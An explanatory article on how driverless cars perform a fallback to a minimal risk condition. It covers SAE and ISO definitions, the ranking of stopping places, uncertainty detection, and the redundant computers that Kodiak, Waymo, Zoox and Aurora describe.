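# Safe-state fallback in driverless vehicles and what crash records can show about it

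## What must a driverless car do when it cannot continue?

In a driverless car, a computer does all the driving, and nobody on board has the job of taking over. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and Baidu runs them in China. When the car cannot continue because a part has broken or it has met weather or roadworks its makers didn't prepare it for, it has to bring the trip to an acceptably safe end by itself. Engineers call this the fallback.

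A driverless car might be in the middle lane of a busy road, moving with the traffic at 60 km/h, when debris hits its roof and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, stops sending data. The cameras and radar still work, but they give a poor picture of the lane on the right, which the car must cross to reach the shoulder. The car could brake in its lane, which exposes its passengers to the traffic behind. It could cross to the shoulder with less information than its designers meant it to have. Or it could continue slowly to the next exit with a known defect.

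Most machines can reach a safe state more easily than a driverless car can. A faulty lift can stop in its shaft, where nothing will run into it, and a train can usually stop on the track because signals hold back the train behind. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that switching off is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, while a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send out warning signals. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) attributes this to their fixed course and the physical barriers that keep everything else out.

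A car stopped on an open road is itself a hazard. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping works only if everyone else can adapt to the stopped vehicle, and lists incidents in which others could not. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. San Francisco's transport agency reported that driverless cars repeatedly stopped in travel lanes and held up buses and streetcars.

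Whether a stop is safe also depends on where the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, regard a stop in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and a stop in a city street as less critical, because city traffic is slower and its drivers are more used to stopped cars. Stopping in a city can still be risky. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and simply brakes in a straight line, with another car behind it. The researchers varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this response could count as unsafe. Because no single state is safe everywhere, the car needs a way to choose one.

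### What the terms mean

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from SAE J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote the document jointly with ISO, the international standards organisation.

The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for, such as kinds of road, weather, time of day and often a mapped part of a city. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

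Under J3016, a fallback is needed when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, as with the lost lidar, or when the car leaves its ODD, as when a snowstorm reaches a car built for fair weather. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop and needed a further category for events that the designers had not considered or had ruled out as too improbable. In such an event, a car may have no broken part and may still be inside its ODD as far as it can measure, which makes the need for a fallback harder to detect.

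The goal of the fallback is a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The driving that gets the car there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. J3016 does not define that term, but ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) uses it for the system's automated response, and the European Union's regulation describes it as a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risk by stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition". Examples include braking in lane and pulling over. Brettin and colleagues would not use the term for a stop that ignores the car's surroundings, even if the car happens to end up somewhere acceptable.

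In the example, the lidar failure starts the fallback. The car then performs the manoeuvre by putting on its hazard lights, slowing, finding a gap and crossing to the shoulder. It has reached a minimal risk condition when it is stopped on the shoulder with its lights flashing.

SAE International's J3016 treats normal driving and the fallback as distinct functions, and notes that being able to perform one does not necessarily mean being able to perform the other. This matters when judging driverless cars, because a car could drive very well for years while hardly anyone sees its fallback operate.

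All of this assumes that the ADS still works well enough to control the car. If the debris had destroyed its computers, or if the backup power had failed after the main supply, the ADS could not plan a manoeuvre. For this case J3016 describes a cruder measure, the failure mitigation strategy, which brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. This is a function of the vehicle, not the ADS, and SAE puts it outside the scope of the document. In either case, the driver behind would see a car standing in the middle lane. Whether the car had performed a fallback or lost the ability to perform one would depend on which systems were still working, and a crash report may not record that.

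### Who performs the fallback

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. At both levels, the automated driving system does all of the driving inside its operational design domain. At Level 3, a person must be ready to step in when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person then takes over or stops the car. At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. A feature that can pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but needs a person where there is none, is still Level 3.

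The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level. SAE International acknowledges that the level expresses the designers' intent and that no complete set of tests could verify it. "Level 4" therefore means that the maker intends the car to perform its own fallback. The label is not evidence that the fallback works, and a car whose fallback fails remains Level 4.

People still support these cars in several ways, and who is responsible for the stop depends on the kind of support. A safety driver is a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system during testing and can take over immediately. J3016 uses the term "test driver", and a system designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when one is present.

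In remote assistance, a distant person gives the car information or advice while the ADS continues to do all the driving. In SAE's example, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time over a wireless link. If a car relies even occasionally on a remote driver to perform its fallback, SAE classes the feature as Level 3.

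The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving matters when the link drops, because only a remotely driven car loses its driver. Brettin and colleagues consider a case between the two, in which an operator is guiding a car through roadworks outside its ODD and the connection degrades halfway. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. The safety argument then depends on the car's own ability to stop and does not require proof that a mobile network will never fail.

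Under the EU's rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a human operator, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin, who studied privately owned cars, found almost no guidance on what to do if the cause remains. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it with a defect, and Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that sometimes neither option will be acceptable.

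### How safe is "minimal"?

SAE International's J3016 requires the stop to be stable and to reduce the risk of a crash, but it sets no limit on the risk that remains, so "minimal risk" does not necessarily mean low risk. The result can range from a halt in the current lane to a drive back to the depot, depending on the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. The definition also counts only crashes, so a car can meet it while blocking an ambulance. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, is a little wider and covers "a collision or other loss".

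Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar whose work SAE cites in J3016, set out the best-developed criticism in a 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Some years earlier, he had proposed ranking stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or even the front of a hospital emergency department. He had also proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the car can achieve now, with all its faults. The *expected* condition is what a working ADS should achieve, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and of the road.

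Three of his cases show where the two come apart:

| What happened | Attainable | Expected | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

The deer example is similar to that of the lost lidar. If the car that lost its lidar brakes in the middle lane because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, it has reached a minimal risk condition under J3016. Smith would still say it has failed, because a car with a working engine and brakes, next to a usable shoulder, should have reached the shoulder. He adds that such a failure may be forgivable, since no system is perfect. At a minimum, he therefore requires the car to stop outside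 an active lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it.

He argues that without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, the definition of Level 4 becomes a tautology. If the condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system that stops reaches it. A design that can only brake in its own lane would then qualify as Level 4, though engineers have long treated that design as the standard example of Level 3.

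This seems logically right, though SAE could reply that J3016 only classifies features and imposes no requirements, so nobody should read it as a safety standard. But some American states have written laws with definitions that roughly follow the levels, and a level whose meaning depends on an undefined stop is a weak basis for a law. Smith concedes the practical difficulty that someone must decide where the ADS ends and the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator could belong to either. His proposal does not create this problem, though, because J3016's failure mitigation strategy already depends on the same distinction.

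Other researchers would set the minimum standard for a stop by its risk instead of its location. Brettin and colleagues use "safe state" only for a state that poses no unreasonable risk, and point out that a minimal risk condition can fall short of this. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, also wanted a hierarchy of stops, and would judge them by how dangerous the position is, how often the car resorts to them, and how soon someone resolves them. Kröger and Brettin suggest that makers might have to exclude a stretch of road from the ODD if the car could not stop acceptably there, even if it could drive there without trouble.

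Risk is the better measure in principle, since a motorway shoulder can be a more dangerous place to stop than a lane in a quiet street. But Kröger and Brettin do not say where the threshold lies, and the law is little help. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found no definition of risk or safety in the EU regulation or in UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for Level 3 cars. Smith's minimum requirement is cruder but easier to check, because anyone can see whether a car is standing in a live lane.

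SAE has not settled the matter, and the April 2021 edition is still the latest it lists. The ISO counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked "to be revised", and DIN, the German standards body, says work on a successor began in August 2023.

The United Nations has changed the name to "mitigated risk condition" in its new regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. In 2020 its expert group had preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). The UN's vehicle forum approved the new regulation in June 2026. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

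"Mitigated" describes the condition more accurately than SAE's own term, even by SAE's definition, but it sets no minimum level of safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed guidance text, says the requirements specify when a car must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. It includes stopping in lane among its examples. In April 2026 SAE submitted two papers to the UN group that are in tension with each other. One, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, held that a car leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location. The other, also in the GlobalAutoRegs catalogue, noted that the regulation neither defines an unsafe stop location nor requires a manufacturer to report that a car has stopped in one.

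A car could thus meet its duty to stop by stopping somewhere dangerous, and the stop would not appear in the crash record unless something hit the car. This leaves open whether a given driverless car's fallback is well designed and how anyone would know.

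## How does the car decide to stop, and where?

The car that lost its lidar in the middle lane has only seconds to decide what to do. Its software first has to detect that the lidar data have stopped, then estimate how soon the car must pull over or halt. With cameras and radar still working, the car might manage another minute in light traffic, but a failing brake would leave it much less time. The software uses the car's speed, remaining sensors and map to work out which stopping places are still within reach. It then compares the risks of getting to each place and of standing there. Finally, it carries out the manoeuvre, changes the plan if a gap in the traffic closes, and warns the drivers behind.

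BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) groups the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final stop into one "minimal risk event", and recommends choosing the manoeuvre and the stop together for the lowest overall risk. A wide shoulder is a poor choice if the car has to cross two busy lanes with limited sensing to reach it. The guide also treats the nature of the trigger as key to the decision. In two examples from BSI's vocabulary, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

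### What sets off a fallback

A component fault is the simplest trigger to describe, though its urgency varies. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes a range of outcomes. With enough backup equipment, the car may finish its trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain roads. If it cannot finish but can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it, it should leave the traffic lane and park. If an axle breaks, the car stops where it is. Traffic can also prevent the car from leaving the lane. In one of the consortium's examples, the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic and the reserve runs out before the car gets to the side of the road, which it could have reached if the road had been empty.

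A car often has more warning when it is approaching the edge of its ODD, because it has the boundary of its service area on a map and can plan a stop before it gets there. Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues (2022) matched triggers to suitable manoeuvres in *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving*, and described the Level 4 case as one in which the car is about to leave its ODD. Weather gives less warning. Kröger and Brettin's list of triggers includes flash ice and local banks of fog. A car may detect ice only when its wheels start to slip, and by then it is already in conditions it was not built for.

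The system may be unable to interpret a scene even when nothing has broken and the car is inside its ODD. Tandon and colleagues point out that a police officer can overrule a traffic light or direct cars by hand into a non-standard lane. A car might detect the officer, the light and the lane correctly and still have no reliable way to determine which to follow. Redundant sensors can also conflict. When they do so on a large scale, the consortium recommends a controlled stop in place, presumably because the software cannot determine which readings are correct.

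After a collision, the car must determine whether it can and should move. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which sets rules for automated valet parking, requires the car to go directly to its minimal risk condition when it "sustains recognised damage". This requirement covers only recognised damage, and a crash may destroy the sensors that would have revealed it. Moving to the kerb can also be the worst response, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

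A passenger may also ask the car to stop, for example because of a fire in the cabin or a threat from another passenger. The consortium, following J3016, does not count this as a fallback, whereas BSI's guide has covered human requests since its second version. Any count of fallbacks therefore depends on which definition the maker uses. The reason for the request should also affect the choice of stop. People in a burning car need to get out quickly, but a passenger who asks to stop because someone outside is attacking the car may be safer if it keeps moving.

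### How the software measures its uncertainty

A dead lidar is easy to detect because its data stop arriving. Detecting that the software has misunderstood a scene is much harder, and engineers have several partial methods for doing it.

The most direct way to detect a fault is to compare sensors. If the lidar detects an object 30 metres ahead and the camera software finds an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. This works well for a fault in a single sensor, but badly when fog degrades both, or when both detect the object and the software that combines their data misclassifies it.

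Engineers can also train several neural networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different part of the data, and compare their outputs for the same image. If five networks place a pedestrian between 19 and 21 metres away, the estimate is probably sound. If their estimates range from 12 to 45 metres, the car should at least slow down. But networks trained on the same data tend to make the same errors in situations that the data rarely covers. If hardly any training images showed a cable hanging across a road, all five may miss it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the road is clear.

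Tandon and colleagues describe a further method, in which the car uses confidence measures for detecting objects, forecasting their paths and planning its own. A typical image classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the classifier gives an object 8 for "car", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "pedestrian" (the scores are invented). The probability of "car" is then

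e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.997

or 99.7%. The probabilities have to add up to 100% over the classes the network has, even for an object that belongs to none of them. The result also depends only on the gaps between the scores. An overturned trailer could therefore get the same 99.7% as a car in plain view, if it happened to have the features that the network associates with cars.

Makers can check such scores against how often the detections are correct. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the detections with 90% confidence are correct. That figure is an average over the test data, and it may not hold in the rare scenes where a fallback matters most. Novelty detectors are meant to find those scenes. They compare the network's internal summary of an image with its summaries of the training images, and flag the image as unfamiliar if the difference is too great. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect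 sign of danger. A detector may flag a harmless bus with a strange advertisement and miss a flooded underpass that looks like any other wet road.

The flooded underpass shows that a model can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. The sensors work and agree, and the picture looks ordinary. Nothing triggers the fallback, so the car drives into the water even if its pullover is well designed. Engineers call the underlying problem a functional insufficiency, a design limit that causes a hazard although nothing has broken. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives false and missed detections as examples and treats them separately from malfunctions.

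An automated fallback can replace only part of what a safety driver does, according to the SafeMRX project by Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation organisation. In a trial, the safety driver steps in when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), when a system fails, or when the automated driving system (ADS) does something wrong. A fallback can handle the first two cases. The third needs other methods, which the project did not cover.

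Kröger and Brettin ran into the same problem when they mapped what could follow from each of five triggers as a tree of yes-or-no questions. In most cases, the car could start its manoeuvre and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits, so they asked whether someone outside would have to monitor the car continuously. They built the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so the exercise shows that such gaps are plausible but not how common they are.

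### The manoeuvres in ISO 23793-1

ISO 23793-1:2024 sorts the manoeuvres by where the car ends up. Types 1 and 2 end in the traffic lane. In type 1, the straight stop, the car brakes along a straight path. In type 2, the in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. The two may end in the same place on a straight road, but on a bend a straight stop can carry the car out of its lane. In type 3, the road shoulder stop, the car has to find a path out of the lane and judge whether the shoulder is free.

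The car is supposed to choose the type of stop that best fits its own condition and the traffic. The framework also lets the car change to another type along the way, which it would need to do if a second sensor failed while it was heading for the shoulder.

ISO describes the manoeuvre as a last countermeasure that should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is usually not the quickest. The car may break traffic rules, for example by stopping in a lane. Ordinary collision avoidance keeps running, so the car can still brake hard for a pedestrian while pulling over. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically.

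ISO counts a temporary stop inside the ODD as ordinary driving, not as a fallback, if the car pauses because conditions around it have changed and the ADS can still do its job. The two kinds of stop can look identical to the driver behind. A maker that classes more of its stops as pauses will have fewer fallbacks to report.

The standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures only for the first two types. A second part covers the shoulder stop, which is more useful than those two on a fast road. ISO (2024) registered this part as a new project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still cited it as a draft in 2026.

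More importantly, both parts exclude the detection of failures and the decision to start the manoeuvre. According to the first part, this is because many different events can start a manoeuvre and the industry has "no general agreement" on how to classify them. A car could therefore pass every test of how it stops and still fail to begin the manoeuvre when it should.

After the manoeuvre, the car has to stay put and other people have to notice it. Under the proposed guidance for the UN regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the stop could include hazard lights. The consortium adds that whatever holds the car in place should work without power. Warning lights help most before the car has stopped, while the drivers behind still have room to react.

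### Ranking the places to stop

In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues give an engineering reason for ranking stops. A maker can limit its safety argument to the ODD, but the argument holds only if the car can stay inside it, and stopping is one way to do that. The car may have lost a lidar, part of its braking or most of its computing power, and no single kind of stop suits all of these failures. With a hierarchy, the car can aim for the best stop still available and move to a lower-ranked one if necessary.

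*Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) ranks stopping places by risk, based on BSI's work. Designated parking areas carry the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane carries the highest. The car would then adjust the ranking for the local geometry, the weather, the traffic, and its passengers or cargo. These adjustments could easily change the order, since a bus lane at three in the morning may well be safer than a soft shoulder after heavy rain.

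Even the hard shoulder is less safe than it sounds. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) names trucks crashing into protective vehicles on the hard shoulder as a major cause of death among German road workers. A stranded robotaxi is less conspicuous than those vehicles, which are meant to be seen, but road workers spend far more time on the shoulder than a car that stops there once. Their deaths show that the shoulder is dangerous but don't show whether the lane next to it would be worse.

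García and colleagues propose changing the road as well as the car. An emergency refuge lane is a long lay-by beyond the hard shoulder. It has room for more than one vehicle and leaves the shoulder free. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, such as on unused land between the exit and entrance ramps of an interchange. It has more space and better protection from traffic, but a damaged car may not be able to reach it. Capacity matters because many cars can need the same few places during a single snowstorm.

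To work out how large a refuge lane should be, the team filmed three cars of different lengths stopping behind a parked car in a lane 2.7 metres wide. Each car made ten stops from each target speed (10, 20 and 30 km/h). The team measured the gap to the parked car, the sideways position, the time taken and the deceleration. The trial helps size the lane, but because the cars' owners drove them, it cannot show whether a car with damaged sensors could park in it.

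Getting back out of a safe harbour can be a problem. A car parked at right angles to the aisle can use its rear corner radar to detect approaching traffic before it moves. García and colleagues note that a car parked at a shallower angle has to reverse some distance before it can do this.

### Stop now, or drive 300 metres?

Suppose the car with the failed lidar can either brake in its lane immediately or continue to a shoulder that begins 300 metres ahead. The numbers that follow are invented and represent serious crashes per 100,000 such events.

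Let *L* be the risk that each minute in the lane adds, *S* the risk that each minute on the shoulder adds, *M* the risk of the 300-metre drive, and *t* the number of minutes until someone recovers the car. Stopping now carries a risk of *L* × *t*. Driving on carries a risk of *M* + *S* × *t*. The shoulder is the better choice when

*M* < (*L* − *S*) × *t*

| Invented case | *L* | *S* | *M* | *t* | Stop in lane | Drive to shoulder |
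|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road, lidar lost | 20 | 1 | 300 | 30 | 600 | **330** |
| Same fault, quick recovery | 20 | 1 | 300 | 10 | **200** | 310 |
| Slow city street, lidar lost | 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | **60** | 115 |
| Fast road, forward sensing almost gone | 20 | 1 | 1,500 | 30 | **600** | 1,530 |

In the first case, the car should drive on. If help arrives within ten minutes, it should stay in the lane, because the wait is too short to justify the risk of driving. The break-even wait is about 16 minutes. On the slow street, a stationary car is in much less danger, so it should stay in the lane despite the half-hour wait. In the last case, it should also stay, because the fault leaves it barely able to detect what it would be driving towards.

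Some faults make an option impossible. At 30 km/h, the drive to the shoulder takes 36 seconds. If the backup power lasts only 20 seconds, the car will stop in the lane about 130 metres short of the shoulder, after taking most of the risk of the drive. The software therefore has to rule out the shoulder before it compares the remaining options.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. In the first case, the answer would change if *M* were almost twice as high, and an estimate for a rare fault could easily be off by more than that. The car also has to estimate *M* with the same damaged sensing that makes the drive risky. Kröger and Brettin diagrammed comparable options but warned that the risk levels were illustrative and that real values could rank the options differently. The formula also treats every minute in the lane as equally dangerous, though the first seconds may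 be the worst, and it leaves out effects such as delaying an ambulance stuck behind the car.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation also allows a compromise between the two options. An operator may request that a stopped car use its remaining capability to creep to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, covering 300 metres would take three minutes. Kröger and Brettin caution that the car may confuse other drivers if it starts moving again after they have got used to it standing still.

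### How much doubt should stop the car?

The software can rarely confirm that something is wrong, so its makers have to choose how likely a problem must be before the car stops. Let *q* be the probability that the car cannot continue safely, *A* the harm expected from a needless stop, and *B* the harm expected from carrying on when the car should have stopped. Stopping is better when *q* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*).

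If carrying on wrongly is 99 times as harmful as stopping needlessly (another invented figure), the car should stop once the chance of trouble reaches 1%. If a needless stop is ten times as harmful on a motorway, with *B* unchanged, the threshold there rises to about 9%. A doubt that justifies stopping in a quiet street might not justify stopping on the motorway. But *B* also rises with speed, which lowers the threshold, so no single threshold will suit every road.

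Even a very good detector will cause needless stops in a large fleet. If a monitor checks each car once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have 36 million checks and 36 needless stops daily. Makers can reduce the number by waiting to see whether the alarm persists. The European Commission's valet parking rules allow this in one case. If a brief positioning error makes a car appear to have left its ODD, the car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. Those cars travel at 30 km/h at most, whereas a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during each second of waiting.

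Both kinds of error occur in service. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 episode in Austin in which several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Stopping may well have been right, but the cars stopped in the wrong places. They also list reports from a California hearing of cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and a car that San Francisco police pulled over in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. These are individual reports with no count of the trips that went well, so they cannot show which error is more common. They also don't show whether the software registered some doubt but the threshold was too high, or registered none.

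Needless stops are also more visible than missed ones. People complain when a stopped car holds up a bus, but when a car carries on after it should have stopped, usually no crash follows and nobody outside the company finds out. This gives makers a reason to set the threshold for stopping too high.

Regulators have so far left the setting to them. The new UN regulation has a clause against unreasonable disruption of traffic, and in April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, to clarify that normal behaviour such as waiting at a junction does not breach that clause. But according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation relies more on monitoring in service and the maker's safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asked standards bodies for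 narrower criteria on when a car that has failed to park should give up and stop in its path.

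## How can the car still stop when its own parts fail?

To reach the place it has chosen to stop, the car needs steering, brakes, some view of the road, a computer to work out the path, and electrical power for all of them. In an ordinary car, the driver can make up for many failures. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and in most cars the brake pedal still works when the electronics are dead. Nobody in a driverless car can do this, so a second set of parts has to take over. For this reason, the driverless truck that Waymo and Freightliner planned to test had two electronic brake controllers, according to CCJ's *Waymo, Freightliner set to test first redundant system autonomous truck*.

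Zoox (2021), which builds robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, calls a system fail-safe if a fault in it does no damage to the device, its users or the surroundings. A fail-operational system also keeps working after the fault. A lift that stops in its shaft when something fails is fail-safe, but a driverless car's brakes have to be fail-operational because a moving car is not in a safe state if its brakes shut off.

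Often the car keeps working with reduced ability, which engineers call degraded operation. Zoox's vehicle normally steers with all four wheels, but it can drive with steering at only one end. It can also travel equally well in either direction. If a sensor degrades, the vehicle can slow down or drive only in the direction where the loss matters less.

How long a backup has to last depends on what the company wants the car to do after a failure. Zoox aims to take riders to their destination on the backup system where it can, and its car may do so after losing one of its two main batteries. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, prefers to stop them on frontage roads just off the highway, according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025).

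During that drive the car may have no spare computer left. Suppose the surviving computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average (an invented figure). The chance that it fails is 1 in 300,000 during a two-minute drive to the shoulder, and 1 in 20,000 if the car carries on for half an hour. The real risk could be higher, since whatever disabled the first computer may also disable the second.

### A computer fails at 65 mph

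Kodiak, another maker of driverless trucks, has demonstrated what its truck does when the main computer fails. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail* covered the demonstration. While the truck was travelling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane, someone in the cab cut a cable to simulate the loss of the computer. The truck moved onto the shoulder and braked.

Duvallet explains in *Fallback* that, before anything breaks, Kodiak's planning software produces one path for normal driving and a second that ends in a controlled stop. He reasons that once a part is damaged, it is too late to start working out what to do. The controller, the software that turns a path into steering and braking, runs on a separate safety computer called the Actuation Control Engine (ACE). Kodiak's design puts two ACEs in each truck.

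When the cable breaks, the ACE loses contact with the main computer. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, that loss alone starts the fallback, whether it comes from a communications failure or a loose cable. The main computer therefore doesn't have to report that it has failed. The ACE switches from the normal path to the fallback path and stops the truck. A separate health monitor looks for less obvious problems by checking more than 1,000 components, including tyre pressure, wiring and software.

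The Drive describes the ACE as plotting the path after the cable is cut, while Duvallet describes a path that already exists. The difference matters because the road can change while the truck is stopping. At 65 mph, the truck covers 29 metres every second, and if it brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², it needs about ten seconds and 140 metres to stop. A stored path is based on the road as the main computer last observed it, so if another driver pulls onto the shoulder during those ten seconds, a safety computer that can only follow the stored path may steer the truck into that car. To plan a new path, the safety computer would need working sensors and software to interpret their data, which is much of what the truck has just lost. Duvallet doesn't explain how much the ACE can detect by itself.

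As a compromise, Ackermann (2023, *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*) developed a stopping function for German research vehicles. It combines an emergency path with its own sensor processing, a collision check and a way to change the speed along the path. With such a function, the car could brake earlier if something appeared in its way, without needing all the abilities of the main system.

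Waymo's approach has changed. Waymo (2016) described a second computer that had only to monitor the main one and, if necessary, pull over or stop, while avoiding places such as the middle of an intersection. *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two independent halves. Both run in normal driving, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. The working half should already have current information about the road, so it has less need of a stored path. But Waymo's website still lists a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop, and the company doesn't explain how the two descriptions fit together. It also doesn't say whether one half can drive at full speed for as long as necessary or only long enough to stop.

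When a health check fails, Aurora's fault management system checks the condition of the rest of the truck and selects a response that engineers chose in advance. After a tyre blowout, for example, the system detects the damage, checks what else still works and pulls over if it can do so safely. Aurora says its trucks have duplicate steering, braking, computing and communication systems, as well as duplicates of several parts of the power supply.

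In these documents, none of the four companies gives a failure rate for its main computer, the time the backup needs to take over, or the share of takeovers that fail. Zoox combines its risks into a predicted number of miles per collision, injury or death, but it does not publish the result, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Outsiders can therefore check that a design includes a second computer, but not how reliable the two computers are together.

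### How much does a second channel help?

Engineers call a set of parts that can do a job by itself a channel. Suppose a car has two channels for stopping, and each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the car needs its fallback. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

or one demand in a million. This is the probability of failure on demand for the pair, and it looks excellent for two fairly ordinary channels.

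Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a bug in software that both run. The 5% is only an assumption. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the shared portion of its failures, the chance that both fail is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. The second, for two separate failures coinciding, is slightly less than one in a million and hardly changes the total. This modest amount of sharing makes the pair about fifty times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

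| Design (invented figures) | Each channel fails on | Shared portion | All channels fail on about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three channels, same shared cause | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two channels, better separated | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two better channels | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 200,000 |

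A third channel adds almost nothing if the same cause disables all three. With shared causes, making each channel ten times more reliable makes a pair only ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times if the channels failed independently. Designers should therefore put most of their effort into finding and removing shared causes. Aurora separates and isolates its backups and calls the risk that they fail together for the same reason "very small", but gives no number. Testing each channel alone would not supply one, because it measures *p*, the chance that a channel fails, but not *β*, the share of failures that come from shared causes.

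A computer and its backup can fail together if they run the same software. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after the same arithmetic error shut down both of its inertial guidance units, which ran identical software. A second identical computer in a car would protect against a burnt-out chip, but an input that triggers a bug and crashes one computer would probably crash the other. A faulty update or map could also stop many cars at once.

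An error in the map can mislead both the main computer and the backup while both are still working. If the map shows a shoulder that roadworks have removed, both may head for it. Shared training data can have a similar effect, and the five networks may all miss a cable hanging across the road.

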